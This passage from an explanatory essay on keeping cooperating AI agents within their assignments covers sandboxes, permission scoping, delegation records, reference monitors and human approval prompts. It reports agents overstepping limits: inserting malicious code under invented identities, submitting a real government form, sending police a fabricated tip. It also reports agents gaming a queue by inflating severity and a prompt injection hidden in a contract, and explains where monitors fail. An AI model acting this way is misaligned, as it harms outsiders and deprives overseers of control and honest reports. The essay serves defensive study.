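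In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The percentages aren't reliable rates, because agents in different runs reused each other's accounts and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort.

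Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI thought that models with safety training didn't need the instruction. A mistake in the task description also led agents in some runs to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't succeed within the intended limits. But other agents exceeded those limits even though they had everything they needed.

AISI's agents went outside their assignment using access they had been given, which makes their actions oversteps in the strict sense. The OpenAI incident was mainly a case of privilege escalation, because the agents gained access that nobody had granted. Better isolation addresses that problem. Even perfect isolation of AISI's own systems would not have prevented the harm in the AISI incident, because it occurred where AISI had left access open.

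Anthropic found milder versions of the same problem in its own work. In October 2026 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Search Engine Journal summarises in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. In one test, an unreleased model lost access to its practice copy of a government form, either because the copy failed to load or because the model closed it by accident. The real form was still accessible, and the model submitted it.

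Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing while it worked through example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content and didn't intend to deceive. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it ten weeks later.

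An agent's instructions can be incomplete, like Haiku's, or false, like the assurance that Claude had no internet access. What the agent can reach depends on how the software and network actually work, including mistakes nobody has noticed. Testers therefore have to check its reach directly, for example by trying to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run.

### How open should a sandbox be?

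OpenAI and AISI had both opened their sandboxes to let agents get software. An agent with no connections can't install a missing package, check today's price or answer a customer. Each connection that makes an agent more useful also gives it a way to affect somebody else.

After its October review, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company dropped some public tests and moved others offline. Anthropic's new tools for blocking unsafe actions stopped every reported case when it tried them, but this was an easy test because the tools were built after the cases were known. During the suspension, Anthropic will learn less from these evaluations about how its models treat live websites,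 where the problems occurred.

AISI prefers a compromise. It is adding detailed network controls that should keep its tests realistic, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time. A similar compromise for a team of agents would give each agent its own sandbox and its own copy of services such as package installation, plus one approved channel for messages. This would cost more to run, but an operator could at least read the channel.

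### Economies with adjustable walls

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose applying the idea to whole markets. They use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Such economies differ in whether people designed them or they grew on their own, and in their *permeability*, or how much they and the human economy affect each other. The researchers expect that, without a change of course, a large and highly permeable economy will emerge by accident, which in practice would mean agents taking part in the existing economy.

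They worry most about speed. Automated trading programs are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and language-model agents could also trade faster than people can react. One of their suggestions is a separate currency for agents. In their example, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for different users. One gives way in exchange for agent currency, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user.

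The currency would also limit how much real money an owner could lose. Suppose the two booksellers' programs had traded in such a currency, and each owner could exchange at most $500 a day for it. A price of 23 million units could then have cost an owner at most $500 before somebody noticed the next morning, plus whatever the agent already held.

Tomašev and colleagues raise the most serious objections themselves. They accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since agents have to buy things from people and ordinary businesses. They call permeability the critical variable that designers can control, but admit that no single company or government controls it, because it depends on everyone's choices. If one marketplace limits exchange, traders can move to another that doesn't.

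Online games are a discouraging precedent. *Open at the Top; Open at the Bottom*, a 2006 paper on complex systems, describes how players began selling virtual goods for real money on sites such as eBay. Some game companies discouraged the trade, while others tolerated it because they thought it was practically impossible to stop. The paper argues that the real economy surrounds every virtual one and will enter it. The OpenAI incident also suggests that isolation is hard to maintain, since even a company with full control of its machines failed to keep its agents apart.

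A sandbox that leaks may still be worth having. An exchange limit would slow a crisis even if some money got around it, giving people time to intervene. But a separate currency limits only what agents spend. An agent could still cancel another user's booking or spread a false claim without spending anything, and a user with a more capable assistant would still tend to get the better deal.

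## What task boundaries prevent and what they miss

A sandbox can keep an agent away from other people's systems, but agents that work together need some of the same ones. On those shared systems, protection has to come from a *task boundary*, a limit on what each agent may do with the things it can access. A boundary can be one sentence in an agent's instructions or a program that blocks every action on another agent's work. Stricter boundaries stop more oversteps but also interfere more with useful work, and even the strictest miss some harm.

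### Written assignments

The easiest boundary to set is a written statement of who is responsible for what. Current models follow such a statement well when it determines what the agent should do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models invented cases in which a written policy determined whether the agent should act or ask its user first. The models were 97.3% to 100% accurate, and in all six errors the model asked when it should have acted.

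Scores like these depend on the agent having the facts that the rule refers to. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which an employee asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may read. Neither its name nor its text mentions the restriction, so the assistant shares it with the rest. Across 60 such cases, agents on five models broke company policy in 95.3% of runs. When the researchers added the general policy to the instructions, the figure fell only to 40.7%, because the agents still had no way to look up which files it covered. The instructions also told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably made both figures worse.

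A written assignment also works less well when an agent gains by ignoring it. Pochampally's models gained nothing by breaking the policy. The agents in Kanchi's incident queue had an equally clear record of who owned which incident, but they were rewarded for beating their peer, and many ignored the assignments.

### Permissions that match the task

If instructions aren't enough, the platform can withhold every permission the task doesn't need. Kanchi doubts that this can work at scale, but *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) provides some evidence that it can. People can't get a new set of permissions for every job, but an agent's job arrives as text, so a program can read it and predict which permissions the agent will need.

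Noyan trained a small language model on 500 invented office requests to choose which permissions an agent needs for each request, then tested it on 100 more. Each request needed some of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, and riskier permissions counted for more in the score. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the risk that comes from giving an agent every permission. Adding the trained model raised the reduction to 84.4%.

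However, that score also improves when the system removes permissions the agent needed. The system withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep this below 10%, and none of the settings tested did. Claude Haiku 4.5, in the same role, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the trained model. So fitting permissions to tasks looks feasible, though for now about one task in five would stop until someone granted more permissions. An agent that is missing a permission may also look for a workaround, as agents did when their ordinary tools failed.

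Permissions of this type would not have protected agent B in Kanchi's build system. Both agents need to cancel and restart jobs, so both would receive that permission, and A could still use it on B's pipeline. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on which tools an agent has from limits on which objects a tool can act on. Protecting B requires the second kind, which the platform can enforce only if it records who owns each pipeline.

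### Authority that narrows at each delegation

Limits also have to hold when one agent delegates work to another. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that summarises a confidential contract and hands the formatting to a worker agent. The worker reads an instruction, hidden in the contract, to send the restrictive clauses to an outside address.

In this system, each agent's authority is a record that a program outside the model controls. The record lists who holds the authority, its purpose, the types of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. When one agent delegates to another, the new record can drop items but can't add any. The orchestrator may read, transform, send and delegate, and may send data to the user or to internal storage. It gives the worker only the power to transform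 the text and send it to the user. If the worker tries to send clauses to the outside address, the program blocks it. The orchestrator couldn't have granted that destination even if somebody had tricked it into trying, because its own record doesn't include it.

Cancelling a record also cancels every record derived from it, which prevents orphaned subagents from doing further damage. In five tests, a worker tried to finish its job after the user had cancelled the orchestrator's task. DelegateGuard blocked all five attempts, while a plain list of approved destinations let them through.

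In a larger test with a small open model, private data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without protection and in 9 with it, while all 45 ordinary jobs still finished. All nine of those leaks occurred in code review, where the approved destination was a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check can stop such leaks if it ignores what a message contains. A harmless comment and one that reveals a secret have the same sender, purpose and destination, so the check must allow both or block both. In a related test, a program that searched for the secret text stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate jobs.

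The protection also depends on the first record being right. When the researchers added one outside destination for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. All of these tests used planted instructions, whereas most oversteps relevant to coordination are innocent. The difference matters little because the check compares an action with a record and would block a mistake just as it blocks an attack.

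### Handoffs with compulsory fields

Giving the next agent narrower authority limits what it can do, but it can still misunderstand its job. Reid and colleagues recommend *structured handoffs*, in which agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. Their example is a contractor who needed to fly to Sydney for a conference.

The booking agent guessed the missing details when the chatbot's request was free text. A form has fields that the chatbot has to complete for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. The chatbot can look up the conference dates and venue itself, but the contractor never mentioned a departure airport or cabin class, so those two fields stay empty. The booking agent then stops and asks the chatbot to get the details from the contractor. It buys the ticket only after every field has a value.

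The form works because it makes missing information visible. A sentence that leaves out the departure city can still seem complete, but a simple program can detect an empty field, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the booking agent's judgement. A form also gives an organisation a natural place to keep logs and run checks.

But a form covers only what its designer thought to include. If it has no field for the price limit, the booking agent still has to guess it. A form can also carry a wrong value, as with the price list in which agent A had changed a second product line. The form could list the product lines A was assigned beside the lines A changed, so that a program could compare them. The platform would have to fill in the assigned lines, since A could misstate them.

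### A check before each action

The most direct way to enforce an assignment is to check every action against it. Kanchi tested two such checks in the incident queue, where two agents compete for one escalation slot. Both agents have enough time to finish, so any missed deadline is avoidable.

One check was a *reference monitor*, a fixed program that compared each action with a written rule and blocked any action on an incident that the written record did not assign to the agent. The other was a judge, a smaller language model that received the agent's name, the proposed action and the record, then allowed or denied the action. The table shows the number of episodes out of 40 in which an agent acted on its peer's incident, then the number in which the peer missed its deadline.

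| Safeguard | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 0 | 27 / 15 | 24 / 14 |
| Reference monitor | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Model as judge | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

With the monitor, the number of crossings is zero by construction. Kanchi counts an action as a crossing only if its target belongs to the other agent, and the monitor blocks every such action, whatever the agents try. A nonzero count would have meant a bug in the program.

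With the monitor, both agents finished on time in all 40 episodes for every model, compared with 16 for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without any safeguard. This wasn't guaranteed, because agents could have delayed each other in other ways. The restriction didn't make the restrained agents late, either. No crossings occurred with the judge, which is also informative because the judge is a language model and could have let some through.

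The monitor needs no model calls and adds no delay. The judge added 10 to 30 calls per episode, with a median of 0.82 seconds per call, and cost less than 50 cents per 40 episodes. It never blocked a legitimate action during the experiment, by the definition Kanchi fixed in advance. But in a separate demonstration, it blocked an action that would have helped the peer, because the action named the peer's incident. It would also block a colleague who tried to move your incident out of the wrong queue.

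These results probably show the checks at their best, since the record was clear and never changed. In a workplace where assignments change every hour, a monitor with an outdated record would block the new owner and let the old one continue. To address a similar problem with approvals, Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action. The system that carries out the action uses up the reservation in the same step. A platform could treat ownership the same way, but each sensitive action would require an extra request.

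### Harm through an agent's own work

An agent can still delay its peer without touching the peer's incident, because a more severe incident can take the slot from one that already has it. Suppose B's incident has a severity of 3 and holds the slot, while A's has a correct severity of 2. If A raises its incident's severity to 4, B loses the slot. The monitor and the judge both allow the change because the incident belongs to A.

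With a safeguard in place, Kanchi recorded five such misreports: two by GLM-5 and one by DeepSeek under the monitor, and two by Sonnet 4.5 under the judge. One of Sonnet's caused the single missed deadline in the table. The number is small partly because the schedule had time to spare, and misreporting would presumably do more damage in a busier queue. Misreporting had no equivalent in the build system, where an agent could harm its peer only by acting on the peer's pipeline. The protection scope enforcement gives therefore depends on how the shared resource is allocated, and a check on ownership is incomplete wherever agents report their own priority.

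The platform can compare each reported severity with an independent estimate, but someone has to supply that estimate without relying on the agent that benefits from it. The platform can't forbid changes to the severity, because an agent that discovers its incident is worse than it looked has to be able to raise it.

### Permitted actions that break a rule together

In the misreporting case, a single action causes the harm. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that actions that are harmless individually can also break a rule in combination. In one experiment, an agent running on the model Qwen3-30B handled a user's calendar. Each disclosure it made was within bounds, but in 22 of 60 runs the disclosures together exceeded what the user had agreed to share. A guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose left 20 failures. A guard that kept a running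 total and refused any disclosure that would exceed the limit left none, and it blocked no harmless runs.

In other cases, a running total doesn't help. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. It offers them slot 10 if the user has an ordinary meeting at another time, but slot 11 if that meeting is a confidential job interview. The user is free in both slots either way, so both offers are allowed. But the choice depends on the private reason, so it can reveal something about it, and nobody can detect this from one offer alone.

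Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a comparison between two runs, *t* and *t′*:

if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*)).

Here low is the request and other ordinary inputs, *D*(hi) is the part of the private information the agent may use, and α(obs) is the part of its output that matters to the policy. Two runs with the same request and the same free slots must produce the same offer.

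Checks on single runs provably can't enforce this rule, because any run taken alone matches itself and so satisfies it. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, however intelligent it is. Nine language models judged the two runs one step at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth objected in 3 trials, compared with 1 trial of a harmless control case. When the same models received both runs together, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials and the other, Llama-4-Maverick, in 17.

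The theorem assumes that the agent still has some choice after it follows the rules. If the assistant always had to offer the earliest free slot, checking a single run would be enough. The theorem also excludes monitors that raise false alarms. A monitor that blocked every offer once the assistant had read the calendar would stop the leak, but it would also stop most of the assistant's useful work. Finally, the theorem concerns one agent. To apply it to a team, a tester would have to hold the other agents' behaviour constant between runs, which is much harder. Even with one agent, a difference between two runs may be due to chance, because language models don't always give the same answer, so comparing runs gives statistical evidence rather than certainty.

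This leaves people who build monitors to accept false alarms, audit the agent offline with many paired runs, or compare runs while it works. Changing what the agent receives is often simpler. If the assistant gets only a list of free slots, its offer can't depend on the reason for a meeting. Such leaks may also be uncommon in good models. An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found none in 80 runs, which makes a true rate above 3.7% unlikely in that setting.

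This theorem doesn't cover severity misreporting. A monitor with the correct severity could catch the misreporting in a single action, so the problem for the monitor in the incident queue was missing information.

### Checks on what an action will do

Kanchi suggests extending existing checks that consider an action's effects or purpose, such as DelegateGuard and Sentinel. DelegateGuard alone would probably not stop misreporting, because A's job includes changing the severity of its own incident.

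Wu and Gong's Sentinel comes closer. It keeps a map of an organisation's people, documents and projects, including restrictions that the agent can't see. When the agent proposes to send, share or delete something, Sentinel applies the action to a temporary copy of the map, tests the result against seven rules, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks for confirmation. In the onboarding example, Sentinel blocks sharing the folder because it would connect a restricted file to an engineer outside the personnel department. Sentinel also tracks what an agent has read. If an agent reads a document meant for a business partner, then a confidential financial report, each reading is acceptable, but Sentinel blocks the agent from emailing the partner a summary of both.

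Wu and Gong tested Sentinel on about 600 completed runs. It judged 93.0% of them correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that searched the visible text for sensitive words and figures. Sentinel caught 267 of the 304 violations and the filter caught 122, with five false alarms each. The test favoured Sentinel because the same researchers wrote the cases, the rules and a complete map, whereas real records have gaps. When a gap prevents Sentinel from deciding, it sends a question to a person, so a less complete map would lead to more questions.

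In the incident queue, a check of this type could predict that raising A's severity would take the slot from B. That alone would not justify blocking the change, because a correct increase has the same effect and the queue is meant to put the worst incident first. The check would also need the correct severity. Predicting effects helps show who would lose from an action, but somebody still has to decide which losses are fair.

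### When an agent should ask

When no rule covers a case, an agent can ask its principal. Zhang and colleagues found fewer oversteps among agents that asked, but asking can help only if agents do it at the right times and people read the questions.

DelegationBench tests agents on 156 short scenarios. In each one, a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. In one version the agent proposes moving a file to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, and in the other it proposes deleting the file permanently. Three computer science students labelled the right responses.

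Ten models often went ahead when the students would have stopped (20% to 59% of those cases) and held back when the students would have acted (19% to 29%). The students agreed with each other only moderately, so some of these apparent mistakes are differences of opinion. Models were stricter than the students about actions nobody had requested. When the instruction no longer asked for the action, the models' rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points, while the share of student votes to act fell only from 81% to 53%.

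Every model asked less often when it did the work itself than when it judged a proposed action, and one went from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. Pochampally can't tell why, because the two situations differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action. Still, a company that tests its agent by asking what it would do may overestimate how often the agent will stop.

The wording of an agent's question also affects whether it acts on the reply. When an agent asked simply for permission and was told "Yes, go ahead with that action," it acted in 97.5% of cases. When it asked about timing, the same reply led to action in only a third of cases, since a plain yes doesn't answer that question.

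People seem to be worse than automated checks at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they receive. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each had one prompt per session replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that includes this classifier, and the testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

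Teams of agents make this worse. If ten agents each ask one person five questions in an hour, that person gets 50 prompts. Human attention is probably better used on fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Reid and colleagues recommend letting fixed rules handle minor, reversible actions, sending irreversible ones to people, and sometimes adding a known mistake to the queue to test whether reviewers catch it. In the build system, A would ask a person before cancelling another agent's job but not before restarting its own.

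### Trained restraint or an outside limit?

Developers can train agents to respect their scope, or build systems that stop them when they don't. Kanchi argues that an agent should keep to its assignment even when nothing forces it to, and that systems outside the model must enforce scope until agents reliably respect it.

The case for training is that it could cover what written limits leave out. No record lists every resource, and no monitor examined here could stop an agent from exaggerating the severity it reports. An agent that cared about its assignment and about honest reporting would need neither the record nor the monitor. It could also make sensible exceptions, such as moving a colleague's misfiled incident after asking. The Claude 5.5 models never interfered with a peer in Kanchi's tests, which suggests that such an agent is possible.

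The argument for outside limits is that nobody can verify a model's disposition. Even the models that held back mostly gave harm to the other agent as their reason, and seldom the limit itself. Good behaviour in one model may also disappear in the next, as Pandey and colleagues note about the agent that passed their audit. A reference monitor applies the same limits whichever model is running, whatever its reward, and whether or not a peer has just cheated. It also records what it blocks.

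Training and enforcement depend on each other more than the debate suggests. Shen's training penalty, for example, worked only because a program could detect each violation. Developers therefore need much the same current, machine-readable record of who is responsible for what, whether they want to train agents to respect each other's work or block them from interfering with it. An organisation that has such a record can enforce it immediately with almost no extra work, and should do so first for actions that another agent can't undo. Training matters most for what the record can't capture, such as whether a report is honest or whether a permitted action is fair to the other agents in the queue.
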